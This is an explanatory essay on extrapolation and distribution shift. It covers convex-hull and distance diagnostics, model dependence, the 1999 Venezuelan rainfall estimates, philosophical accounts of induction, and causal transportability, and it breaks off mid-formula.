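# Extrapolating beyond observed data: how learning agents should treat, test and act on the conclusions

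## What counts as extrapolation?

Extrapolation is prediction at a point outside the observed data, while interpolation is prediction at a point among them. A doctor who has treated only adults extrapolates when choosing a dose for a child, and a bank extrapolates when it applies a lending formula based on years of low interest rates in a year of high ones. Both are learning agents, meaning people, organisations or machines that form predictions from data and act on them. To decide how far to trust their extrapolations, agents need a way to tell which predictions are extrapolations, and researchers disagree about where to draw that line.

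A survey of workers might record each person's yearly income and years of schooling, which run from 8 to 20. That span is the range of the data. An agent can use the survey to build a model, a rule (usually a formula) that turns an input (schooling) into a prediction (income). Fitting the model means adjusting the formula until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded incomes. Suppose the best straight line rises by $1,000 for each extra year. In 2006, the political scientists King and Zeng pointed out in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that such a line also implies $10,000 for ten more years of schooling and $50,000 for fifty more. The last figure is absurd, but you can't tell that from the formula alone. A good fit between 8 and 20 years is evidence only about that range. Further outside it, the prediction depends more and more on having chosen a straight line over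 a curve that fits the survey just as well. King and Zeng call this problem model dependence.

Distribution shift is a broader term for a difference between the conditions an agent learned from and those in which it acts. Using the survey to predict the income of someone with 25 years of schooling is a shift beyond the observed range. Using a survey from 1990 to predict incomes today is also a shift, even if everyone involved has between 8 and 20 years of schooling, because the pay that goes with a degree may have changed. The prediction from the 1990 survey is an interpolation if schooling is the only input, but an extrapolation if the calendar year is also an input. Whether a prediction extrapolates therefore depends on which inputs the agent has chosen to record.

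### The convex hull

With one input, the smallest and largest recorded values mark the boundary. With several, the usual criterion is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. For two inputs it has the outline of a rubber band that has snapped tight around pins in a board. In any number of dimensions, a point x lies in the hull of the data points x₁, …, x_N exactly when it is a weighted average of them:

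x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where every α is at least 0 and the α's add up to 1.

Predicting at such a point is interpolation, and predicting anywhere else is extrapolation.

Checking each input separately can miss extrapolation when the inputs are correlated, as age and schooling are. Suppose the survey also records age and covers workers from 16 to 30. A 17-year-old with 19 years of schooling is inside both ranges. But everyone in the survey started school at five or later, so nobody's schooling exceeds their age minus five, and any weighted average of these people obeys the same limit. At 17 the limit is 12 years, so a 17-year-old with 19 lies outside the hull.

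Extrapolation can be harder to spot in real data. King and Zeng took a data set compiled for research on state failure and asked whether it could support a prediction about Canada if it had become an autocracy in 1996. The data included both autocracies and Canada, so each value was familiar on its own, but the combination lay outside the hull. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990, just after the country had become a democracy, lay inside the hull because there had been autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects.

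Computing the hull itself is impractical with more than eight or nine inputs, because the number of faces grows too quickly. King and Zeng instead search directly for weights that reproduce the new point as a weighted average of the observed points. If no such weights exist, the point is outside the hull. The search is a linear programming problem, which standard methods can solve in seconds even with a great many inputs.

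### Nearly every new point lies outside

Each input counts as one dimension, and many modern data sets have thousands. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs for testing image recognition, consists of 3,072 numbers. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that above roughly 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any data set of realistic size. A point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every data point in at least one direction, which can be any mixture of the inputs. Adding dimensions adds more directions in which this can happen.

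For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d samples, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. Below that threshold, the chance that a new point falls inside the sample's convex hull shrinks to zero as d grows. They also claim that above it new points almost surely fall inside, which is wrong. The theorem they rely on concerns only whether every point in the sample is a corner of the hull. A sample can be large enough for one of its points to fall inside the hull of the others while that hull still covers almost none of the ball.

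Covering the ball takes far more samples. In *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved that the number grows like d^(d/2), which is 10^100 at d = 100. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, they give about e^(d/2), or some 5 × 10^21 samples. The number depends heavily on the shape of the data. For points scattered evenly through a cube, Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, quote a threshold of about 2.14^d, or 10^33. These results hold in the limit of very large d, so the figures for 100 dimensions show only the rough scale. The results support the main conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues more strongly than that group's own formula does.

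Real images behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, a neural network already trained to recognise photographs, to condense each image in three collections into 512 numbers. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Collection | Training images | Inside, 10 numbers | Inside, 20 numbers | Inside, 30 numbers |
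|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

How often interpolation occurs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. Natural images may fill only a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel patterns, but interpolation can still be rare because a curved sheet with few dimensions can need a flat space with many to hold it. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data along a single curve, which has one dimension however much it twists. Interpolation became rare as the curve wound through more dimensions. When the data instead lay in a flat space of four dimensions, adding further dimensions around it made no difference.

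Image classifiers nevertheless label most test images correctly. If nearly all those images lie outside the hull, then lying outside cannot by itself mean that a prediction is likely to fail, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new data. Some predictions outside the hull are still riskier than others. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, also found every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 outside the hull, and measured how far. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Random points would have been much farther away. Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope,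 as when a classifier of animals and vehicles is given a handwritten digit and confidently labels it a cat.

In lower dimensions the hull is still somewhat useful. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, studied 109 public data sets with 2 to 3,758 inputs and found that whether a point lies inside or outside the hull is relevant to how well models predict it. They add that a point just outside the hull but close to known cases can be easier to predict than a point inside it where data are sparse. They also show that the test stops working when inputs outnumber data points, because the data then occupy a flat slice of the space with no volume, and a new point will almost surely fall outside it.

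### Distance from the data

An alternative is to replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance. King and Zeng recommend one that the statistician J. C. Gower devised. For two points i and j with K inputs each, it is

G² = (1/K) × Σₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / rₖ,

where rₖ is the range of input k in the data. In words, take the gap between the two points on each input, divide it by the range of that input, and average the results. A value of 0 means identical points, and 0.3 means a gap of 30% of the way across the data. Compare the 17-year-old who has 19 years of schooling with a 24-year-old who has 18. The ages differ by 7 out of a range of 14 and the schooling by 1 out of 12, so the distance is (0.50 + 0.08)/2, or about 0.29.

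A new point has one such distance to every data point, so an agent needs a way to summarize them. King and Zeng suggest calculating the share of the data that lies closer to the new point than the typical distance between two data points, which was about 0.1 in their data on countries. That share was roughly a quarter for Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 and almost zero for Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996. The share can also show that a point lies in an empty region surrounded by the data, which the hull can't.

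Distance measures also have weaknesses. Gower's measure gives every input equal weight, whether or not it affects the outcome. Because it is an average, adding many unrelated inputs pushes all distances towards a common value. Yousefzadeh notes that pixel-by-pixel distance between images can mislead, because moving a cat from one side of a picture to the other changes many pixels but not the correct answer.

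### The support of the distribution

Another definition is based on the process that produced the sample. It counts a prediction as an extrapolation only if it is made outside the support of the distribution, which is the set of values the process could produce. This definition is attractive in theory because, if the true relationship is continuous, enough data from the same process would reveal it anywhere on the support without further assumptions about its form, but no amount would do so outside the support.

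Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, used this idea to criticize both the hull and Gower's measure. They simulated data in which, by their definition, there was no risk of bias from extrapolation, and the two diagnostics often indicated a risk anyway. They traced this to what they call the n/k problem, in which the diagnostics become more likely to indicate extrapolation as the number of data points n falls relative to the number of inputs k. They concluded that the tests are too severe for many data sets in political science.

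In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) considered a single input with data at 0, 1 and 3 and a question about the value 200. If the agent assumes that the data come from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, then 200 is in the support (the range of values the distribution allows) and the prediction is not an extrapolation. If the agent assumes a bell curve, the support is the whole number line and no prediction is an extrapolation. The support is almost never known in practice, so under this definition, whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on an assumption when it should depend on the data.

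King and Zeng also defended the diagnostics' sensitivity to the number of data points (n) and the number of inputs (k). Dividing each of ten inputs into ten bands makes 10 billion cells, and a thousand data points leave nearly all of them empty. When King and Zeng reran the simulation, the average distance from a data point to its nearest match in the comparison group grew as n fell and as k rose, so the diagnostics were responding to a real scarcity of nearby data.

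King and Zeng have the better argument about the definition, since an agent can compute a hull or a distance but can usually only guess at a support. The complaint about severity still holds, at least for the hull. King and Zeng are right that a data set of any size may have all or none of its questions inside the hull, depending on its structure and on what the researcher asks. But with hundreds of inputs, nearly every question falls outside, so the test is little help in choosing which predictions to check first. Distance can still rank them if the inputs are few enough and relevant enough for closeness to be informative.

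### Hyperpolation

Sometimes a prediction departs from the data in a direction in which the data do not vary. For example, if every worker in a survey lives in Norway, a prediction for Brazil changes an input, country, that was constant in the data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) calls this hyperpolation and defines it using the affine hull, which consists of all weighted sums of the data points whose weights add up to 1, with negative weights allowed. If the data points lie on a line, their affine hull is the whole line. Interpolation stays inside the convex hull, extrapolation leaves the convex hull but stays inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation leaves both. Under the plainer definition, which counts any prediction outside the observed data as extrapolation, hyperpolation is an extreme form of extrapolation. It is also common, since almost every new point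 requires it when inputs outnumber data points.

Data can offer guidance about a direction in which they never vary. Ord illustrates this with the patch of light that a lamp throws on a wall. The edge of the patch is a hyperbola, f(x) = √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives f(x, y) = √(x² + y²), which describes a cone, and the hyperbola is the slice of that cone at y = 1. Someone who recognises the cone can predict whether an object held well away from the wall will catch the light, although every observation came from the wall. This works because the cone is simpler than its slice, with one fewer arbitrary constant. Infinitely many other surfaces pass through the same curve, including one that repeats it unchanged at every distance from the wall, so the prediction rests on a preference for simplicity as well as on the data.

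Many cases have no such neat solution. For example, imagining the next few seconds of film from a single photograph is hyperpolation into time, and no formula determines a single continuation. If the photograph shows autumn leaves, a viewer can still be confident that they will fall from the tree rather than rise to it, but that confidence comes from a lifetime of watching things fall.

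## Why are conclusions beyond the data less secure?

An agent that has many observations at exactly the point in question can average them without a formula for how the outcome depends on the inputs. At any other point, it has to infer the outcome from observations made elsewhere, and the result depends partly on its assumptions. King and Zeng proved that these assumptions can affect the result more as the distance from the observations grows.

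### How far two models can disagree

Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the predictions of two models at a point x, and let X* be a central point of the data, such as the average of all the points or of a large cluster near x. The proof assumes that the models fit about equally well where data are plentiful, so that g₁(X*) and g₂(X*) are almost the same. It also assumes that neither model is too steep. Between any two points in a region that contains both the data and x, the first model's prediction changes by at most L₁ times the distance between the points, and the second model's by at most L₂ times that distance. This is the Lipschitz condition, which allows bends and corners but no jumps.

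Adding and subtracting the predictions at the centre splits the gap at x into three parts:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)].

The total can't be larger than the sizes of the three parts added together. The first is at most L₁ times the distance from x to X*, the second is at most L₂ times that distance, and the third is close to zero. So, apart from the small gap at the centre,

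‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × ‖x − X*‖.

Two models reach this upper bound only if their predictions change in opposite directions at the maximum slope. King and Zeng conclude that predictions farther from the data are more likely to be model dependent. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that they can be, since two models may stay close together at any distance.

The bound also limits only how much two models disagree, and both can make the same mistake. *Extrapolation is a Bad Idea*, a lesson from the teaching site Math for College, fits a single polynomial and a cubic spline (a chain of short curves that join smoothly) exactly through the year-end values of the NASDAQ share index from 1994 to 1999. For the end of 2000, the polynomial gives 9,128 and the spline 5,946, a gap of about 3,200. The index closed at 2,471, about 3,500 below the spline's prediction.

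The bound would limit error if one of the two models were the true function. But the agent would then need to know how steep that function can be where it has no observations.

### A line and a curve

Suppose an agent has one observation at each of x = 0, 1, …, 10, with random noise of standard deviation σ = 1, and fits a straight line. If the true relationship is straight, the error in predicting a new observation at x has standard deviation

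s(x) = σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of observations (11), x̄ is their average position (5), and the sum in the last term comes to 110. The 1 under the root is the noise in the new observation, 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term comes from uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with distance, and it grows slowly at first. The result is 1.04 at x = 5, 1.15 at x = 10 and 1.77 at x = 20. Ten units past the last observation, the usual 95% interval is still only about ±3.5.

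If the true relationship also has a slight curvature, 0.05x², the fitted line absorbs most of it. The best straight line through 0.05x² at these 11 points is 0.5x − 0.75, leaving a remainder of 0.05 × [(x − 5)² − 10]. Inside the data the remainder is never more than 0.75, which is less than the noise. At x = 20 it is 10.75, about six times the standard deviation that the formula gives there.

The agent is unlikely to notice the curvature beforehand. If it fits a curve, its estimate of the coefficient of x² has a standard error of about 0.034, so the true value of 0.05 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Even if the agent knows the noise level, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the curvature in only about three data sets out of ten.

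King and Zeng's bound holds here but is loose. If the truth is 0.05x² alone, the line has a slope of 0.5 and the curve's slope reaches 2 at x = 20. The bound multiplies the sum of these slopes by the distance from the centre, 15, and adds the gap of 0.5 at the centre, which gives 2.5 × 15 + 0.5 = 38. The actual gap at x = 20 is 10.75, because the line and the curve both rise, while the bound allows for them moving in opposite directions.

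An agent could protect itself by allowing for curvature from the start. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction error for three models, assuming in each case that the model's form is correct.

| Model | At x = 5 | At x = 10 | At x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| Line plus an x² term | 1.10 | 1.26 | 7.55 |
| Line plus x² and x³ terms | 1.10 | 1.34 | 40.3 |

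Within the range of the data, the extra terms add almost no uncertainty, so the choice of model hardly matters. At x = 20, that choice changes the stated uncertainty more than twentyfold. King and Zeng write that the usual interval is accurate conditional on the model. It covers uncertainty about the line's height and slope but not about whether to use a line, so it gives no indication of the miss of 10.75. Searching for a better-fitting model doesn't help much either when all the candidates fit the same 11 points. King and Zeng advise looking for better data or better theory, or asking a different question.

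### The Venezuelan storm of 1999

On 15 December 1999, 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on Venezuela's coast, almost three times the previous record. The United States Geological Survey reports an estimate that floods and landslides killed 15,000 to 30,000 people. Coles and Pericchi (2003) write in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* that earlier analyses with simple methods had given no particular cause for concern.

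Hydrologists describe the rarity of a storm by its return period. An event with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of happening in any one year. To estimate it they usually take the largest daily rainfall of each year and fit a probability distribution to those maxima. The traditional choice, the Gumbel distribution, has a location m and a scale s. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution adds a shape parameter ξ and becomes the Gumbel as ξ approaches zero. For a rare rainfall z, the return periods are roughly

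Gumbel: T ≈ exp((z − m)/s)

GEV: T ≈ (1 + ξ(z − m)/s)^(1/ξ).

The shape parameter plays the same role as the curvature term in the example above. The figures here use m = 50 mm and s = 20 mm, close to the values that Hernández, Guenni and Sansó (2006) fitted to the airport's record in *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall*. A day with 100 mm of rain comes about every 13 years under the Gumbel and every seven or eight years under a GEV with ξ = 0.25, a difference that is hard to detect in forty years of data. A day with 410 mm comes about every 66 million years under the Gumbel and about every 900 years under the GEV.

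Analysts found gaps of this size in the real record. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares several models of annual and daily rainfall. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) fits a related distribution to the rainiest days of December to April, first to roughly the top 3% of days and then to the top 1%. These estimates date from after the storm but use records that end before it.

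| Model | Return period of 410 mm in a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting values | 17.6 million years | Sisson and colleagues |
| Gumbel, averaged over plausible values | 2.17 million years | Sisson and colleagues |
| GEV, best-fitting values | 4,280 years | Sisson and colleagues |
| GEV, averaged over plausible values | 660 years | Sisson and colleagues |
| Daily data with two seasons, averaged | 130 years | Sisson and colleagues |
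| Top 1% of days | 30 million years | Süveges and Davison |
| Top 3% of days | 600 years | Süveges and Davison |

The first three rows separate uncertainty about m and s from uncertainty about the distribution's shape. Averaging over the plausible values of m and s, while keeping the Gumbel form, shortens the return period by a factor of eight. Letting the shape vary shortens it by a factor of about 4,000. An agent that reported only its uncertainty within the Gumbel model would have left out nearly all of the uncertainty about the return period.

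The fit to past data showed little sign of the problem. According to Süveges and Davison, no diagnostic indicated that the Gumbel fitted the earlier maxima badly, and neither of their own two fits looked poor. Their estimates of the shape parameter were −0.03 and 0.27, each with a standard error of 0.14. The higher threshold, which theory generally favours, gave the estimate of 30 million years. *A critical review of probability of extreme rainfall* describes a similar pattern in long rainfall records elsewhere. The Gumbel does well for return periods of 5 to 10 years but can seriously underestimate the largest rainfalls, yet it would have looked appropriate if only part of the record had existed.

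Süveges and Davison suggest that the rain came from a mixture of weather processes, with frequent storms of limited range dominating most of the record and a rarer kind occasionally producing enormous totals. *Dragon-kings* (2012), an overview of outsized events, describes a later analysis by the same pair that sorted the airport's rainfall into three types, of which only long rainy periods had a heavy tail. There is no reason to expect a formula fitted mostly to one process to hold for another.

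The theory behind the formulas is also a problem, because it describes the limit as each maximum is taken over more and more observations. Belzile and Davison (2020) point out in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* that real samples fall short of that limit. The best-fitting shape changes with the level of rainfall, so they conclude that extrapolation far beyond the data will inevitably be biased.

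Other evidence did point to the danger. Belzile and Davison mention a storm in February 1951, ten years before the airport's daily series begins, when a nearby mountain station recorded 529 mm. In *Debris-flow and flooding hazards associated with the December 1999 storm in coastal Venezuela*, Wieczorek, Larsen and colleagues (2001) found from deposits and historical records that floods and debris flows of similar size had struck the region before. The rain gauge was also unreliable in extreme rainfall. Sisson and colleagues note that one extreme rainfall broke the recording equipment, so the next day's rainfall went unrecorded.

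The shorter return periods are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers who estimated them knew what had happened. A more flexible model usually makes disasters look more likely, so it is easy to recommend one after a disaster. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the averaged GEV of Sisson and colleagues puts the thousand-year daily rainfall at 1,404 mm, compared with 312 mm under the best-fitting Gumbel, and they concede that such levels may be physically unrealistic. Estimates still varied widely when researchers added the 1999 storm to the Venezuelan data. Süveges and Davison's two fits then gave return periods of 65 and 300 years, and Hernández and colleagues estimated about 500 years, with high uncertainty.

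### When interpolation fails

Interpolation also relies on assumptions, but usually less heavily. Suppose the true value changes by at most L for each unit of x, and the agent's measurements have no noise. If the agent predicts the value of the nearest observation, its error is at most L times the distance to that observation. With L = 2 and observations one unit apart, the largest possible error between them is 1, because no point is more than half a unit from an observation. Ten units past the last observation, the largest possible error is 20. More measurements inside the range can reduce the error between observations, but they don't reduce this 20.

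By the same reasoning, predictions inside the observed range can also be wrong. The error could reach 4 in the middle of a gap four units wide, but only 0.2 at a tenth of a unit past the last observation. A point's distance from the data can therefore matter more than whether it lies inside the range.

An agent can also interpolate badly by choosing a model that is much steeper than the truth. Suppose the truth is a smooth bump, y = 1/(1 + (x − 5)²), and the agent observes it exactly at x = 0, 1, …, 10. Exactly one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all 11 points. It correctly gives 0.06 at x = 9 and 0.04 at x = 10, but at x = 9.5 it gives 1.58 where the truth is 0.05. Halving the spacing, to 21 points, makes the error larger, and the new polynomial falls to about −40 at x = 9.75. This is called Runge's phenomenon. The polynomial already fits every observation and the data contain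 no noise, so neither a better fit nor more evenly spaced points would fix the problem. A spline or a less flexible curve would stay much closer to the bump.

In other cases, the quantity being predicted jumps. A kilogram of water takes up about 1.09 litres at −10 °C and 1.00 litre at 10 °C. A straight line between the two measurements gives 1.05 litres at −1 °C, but the water is still ice then and takes up 1.09 litres. An agent can't tell from the two measurements that there is a threshold between them, or where it is. King and Zeng's proof doesn't cover such jumps unless the inputs already record them, for instance by noting whether the water is frozen. If the agent doesn't know to record that, it can still find the jump by measuring at every degree across the gap.

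## What can justify an extrapolation?

Measuring at more points can reveal a jump inside the observed range, but beyond that range an agent needs some other reason to trust its formula. In 1831 the astronomer John Herschel warned that a formula fitted to a small part of the possible range will probably mislead in extreme cases. For example, experimenters had squeezed air to as little as a fiftieth of its normal volume and found that its density rose in proportion to the pressure. Herschel pointed out that this can't be exactly true, because then there would be no limit to how dense air could become. Analogies with other substances suggested that enough pressure would turn air liquid.

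Herschel was right about the formula. At room temperature it is accurate to about 1% up to 100 atmospheres, but at 500 atmospheres air takes up about 30% more space than the formula predicts, mainly because the molecules take up room. His own prediction was also an extrapolation, and it was less successful, because no pressure will liquefy air unless it is colder than about −140 °C. Physicists worked out this condition only decades later.

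Herschel called formulas that come straight from fitting measurements "empirical laws", and he regarded them as unverified. Besides the law for air, he mentioned a formula for human mortality that the physician Thomas Young published in 1826.

### Empirical laws and causes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in *A System of Logic* that such laws are unsafe because most regularities depend both on the laws that govern each cause and on how the causes happen to combine. The planets move in ellipses because of the sun's gravity and the speeds they happened to have. With other speeds, the same gravity would have produced different orbits. Coal on Earth lies on certain kinds of rock, but Mill saw no reason to expect this on the moon, where the layers may have formed in another order.

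An empirical law is a regularity whose cause is unknown. An agent that relies on one doesn't know which combination of causes the law depends on, so it can't tell where that combination is no longer present. Mill concluded that such a law is reliable only within the limits of time, place and circumstance in which people have observed it. More observations of the same kind don't remove this restriction. An agent can remove it only by running an experiment that changes one factor while the others stay fixed, or by deriving the law from causal laws it already knows.

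Taken literally, the restriction would rule out expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, since tomorrow is outside the observed period. Mill therefore allowed extensions to "adjacent" cases. Suppose people have watched the sun rise for 5,000 years. Anything that could prevent tomorrow's sunrise must already exist, or its causes must, but it has had no noticeable effect in all that time. Known causes don't build up imperceptibly for 5,000 years and then become overwhelming in a day. A sudden combination of separate causes could prevent the sunrise, but none has done so in 5,000 years, which shows that such combinations are rare. The argument is much weaker for the next 20,000 years, because a slow process could add up or a distant body could arrive in that time.

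An agent that knows the causes of a pattern can extrapolate it further, and sometimes learns that it should stop sooner. Mill imagined a man who had heard the Niagara Falls all his life without seeing them, and who assumed that the sound would last forever. If the man knew that the sound came from water wearing away a barrier of rock, he could estimate when it would end. Extrapolating to other places is harder than extrapolating to other times, because a cause that exists here need not exist elsewhere. Someone who knew that day and night alternate because of rotation in sunlight could extend the pattern to other planets, but someone who had only observed it on the Earth and moon could not.

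Mill does not specify how close a case must be to count as adjacent. His argument that the sun will rise tomorrow also depends on dangerous combinations being rare, which is less reassuring when the event that matters is itself rare. The Venezuelan storm of December 1999 came directly after almost forty years of daily rainfall records, so it was adjacent to them in time.

### Which pattern to extend

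An agent that stays close to its data still has to choose which pattern to continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Taking 2050 as the cutoff, an object is grue if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald dug up in 2051 will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

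Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, blue if examined before 2050 and otherwise green. A speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen, so the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. That describes a sensible habit but doesn't explain why it should keep working.

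### Facts about the domain

The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule can settle which patterns to extend. One of his examples is the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number could be 9 if these are the odd numbers, or 11 if they are 1 and the odd primes, and the numbers alone don't determine which. Suppose, though, that they are the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, which Galileo studied. If their proportions are the same whatever length of interval the agent chooses, that one fact about falling bodies is enough to determine the next number, because the total distance must then grow as a power of time, tᵖ. The total after two intervals is 1 + 3 = 4 times the total after one, so 2ᵖ = 4 and p = 2. The totals after four and five intervals are therefore 16 and 25, and the next number is 25 − 16 = 9.

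Norton argues in his material theory of induction that every sound inference beyond the data depends on such facts about its own domain. His main example is Marie Curie, who had extracted only specks of radium chloride from several tons of ore residue when she described its crystals in general terms. Her generalization was justified because crystallographers had learned during the nineteenth century that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, whatever the size of the sample. Some substances have more than one, so she was still taking a risk. A rule such as "some As are B, so all As are B" couldn't have justified her generalization, because it would equally imply that all the crystals are the same size as hers.

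The theory also distinguishes bad luck from bad reasoning. If the climate is stable, an agent can justifiably infer from many snowy winters that the next will be snowy, though it may be wrong by chance. If the climate is warming, the same inference has no support, even if it happens to snow.

An obvious objection is that the supporting fact also needs support. The rule about crystals was based on other substances, and Curie applied it to a new element. In 2010 the philosophers John Worrall and Thomas Kelly made a general version of this objection. If each inference requires a fact broader than the observations, then an agent that starts with only particular observations has no such fact and can't make its first inference. If it borrows one, that fact needs another to support it, and so on without end.

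Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that an agent can start by assuming the fact it needs, as long as it later finds evidence for that fact or gives up the inference. The evidence can come from several separate fields instead of from ever broader facts. For example, physicists believe in the conservation of energy because of separate work on pendulums, steam, chemical reactions and electric currents, and results in each field strengthen the others. Some of this support is circular. Norton considers a circle harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the conclusion undetermined, and he thinks further research usually removes such faults. Norton (2026), in *Reply by the Author*, acknowledges that no simple demonstration can show that a mature science is secure, so scientists have to check it part by part.

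This is a good answer for mature sciences, but it helps less where few other results bear on the assumption, as is often the case when an agent extrapolates. The only strong test of the assumption may be the outcome the agent is trying to predict. Norton accepts that justification in a young science may be only partial. The theory is useful for extrapolation because it identifies the kind of fact an agent should look for, one that there is independent reason to believe still holds at the new point.

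### Shared mechanisms

In medicine and public policy, the new point is often a different population. Researchers test a substance on rats and want to know how it affects people, or they test a programme in one country and want to use it in another. The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in 2008 that knowledge of mechanisms, the chains of causes that produce an effect, can support such extrapolations.

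The difficulty is what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats through some intermediate change. To apply the result to humans, researchers need to know that humans are similar enough to rats. But if they show that, in humans, the substance causes the same change and the change leads to cancer, they have answered the question from human evidence and did not need the rat study.

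Steel's way out is to compare only part of the mechanism. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which is another cause of the disease. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, represents the mechanism in animals as a chain:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

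C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is cancer and the other letters are intermediate stages. Suppose biologists suspect that humans differ from animals only at Z and E, and that every effect of exposure on cancer has to pass through E. Then they need to check only E. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in animals, no difference at an earlier stage has blocked the effect. This supports the conclusion that aflatoxin can cause cancer in humans, but not an estimate of how much it causes.

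Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects that the method demands too much knowledge. Researchers often don't understand the mechanism even in the animals or groups they can study freely, and they also have to know where the two populations are likely to differ. Reiss also argues that researchers should extrapolate only if r × q is greater than p, where q is the probability that a claim is true of the animals, r is the probability that it carries over to humans, and p is the probability that the best direct study of humans would give the claim. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.85, then q has to be more than about 0.82.

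The comparison is too strict, because r × q leaves out the cases in which a claim is false for the animals but true for humans. If q is 0.82 and a substance harmless to the animals still has a 30% chance of harming people, the probability of harm to people is 0.85 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18, or about 0.75. Researchers can also combine animal and human evidence instead of choosing between them. Reiss recommends something close to this. He would start with a hypothesis about humans, ask what evidence would support it or rule out its rivals, and use animal experiments where they help.

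Khosrowi's criticism concerns policies that nobody has tried in the new place. With aflatoxin, people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused it. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and a government elsewhere wants to know if they would work there. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the new country has received a net, there are no data on how many people would hang one up. Handing some out would provide the data, but it would also be a trial of the policy, which brings back the circle.

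Khosrowi suggests other kinds of evidence, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with nets. Residents may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead, so researchers need to check their answers. Still, an answer such as "we would fish with them" could prevent an expensive mistake.

### Transportability

In papers from 2011 onwards, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when an agent can calculate an effect in one population from an experiment in another. They call such an effect transportable. Their method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An extra node, S, points to each variable whose behaviour may differ between the populations.

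Khosrowi mentions an effect that suits a small diagram. Smaller classes improve test scores, and they do so more when the teachers are better. Let X be class size, Y test scores and Z teacher experience. The diagram has three arrows:

- from class size to scores (X → Y)
- from teacher experience to scores (Z → Y)
- from S to teacher experience (S → Z), because the two regions have different mixes of teachers.

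There is no arrow from S to scores. This means that teachers with the same experience and classes of the same size would produce the same range of scores in both regions. The diagram also contains no hidden factor that influences both experience and scores. Under these conditions, once an agent has set X and knows Z, learning which region a class is in tells it nothing more about Y. The effect is then transportable by the formula

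P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

The star marks the new region, and do(x) means that someone sets the class size to x instead of observing it. The formula averages the experimental results for each level of teacher experience, weighted by the new region's mix of teachers. Suppose smaller classes raise scores by 8 points under experienced teachers and by 2 points under new ones. If 75% of the teachers in the experiment were experienced, the average gain was 6.5 points. If only 25% are experienced in the new region, the predicted gain is 3.5 points.

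The formula allows the mix of experience levels to differ in the new region, but it requires experimental results for every level that occurs there. If some teachers there have less experience than any in the experiment, the agent still has to extrapolate the effect for them, and the diagram does not show how.

The bed nets have a different diagram, X → Z → Y, where X is receiving a net, Z is hanging it up and Y is malaria. S again points to Z, since people in the new country may use nets differently. The formula becomes

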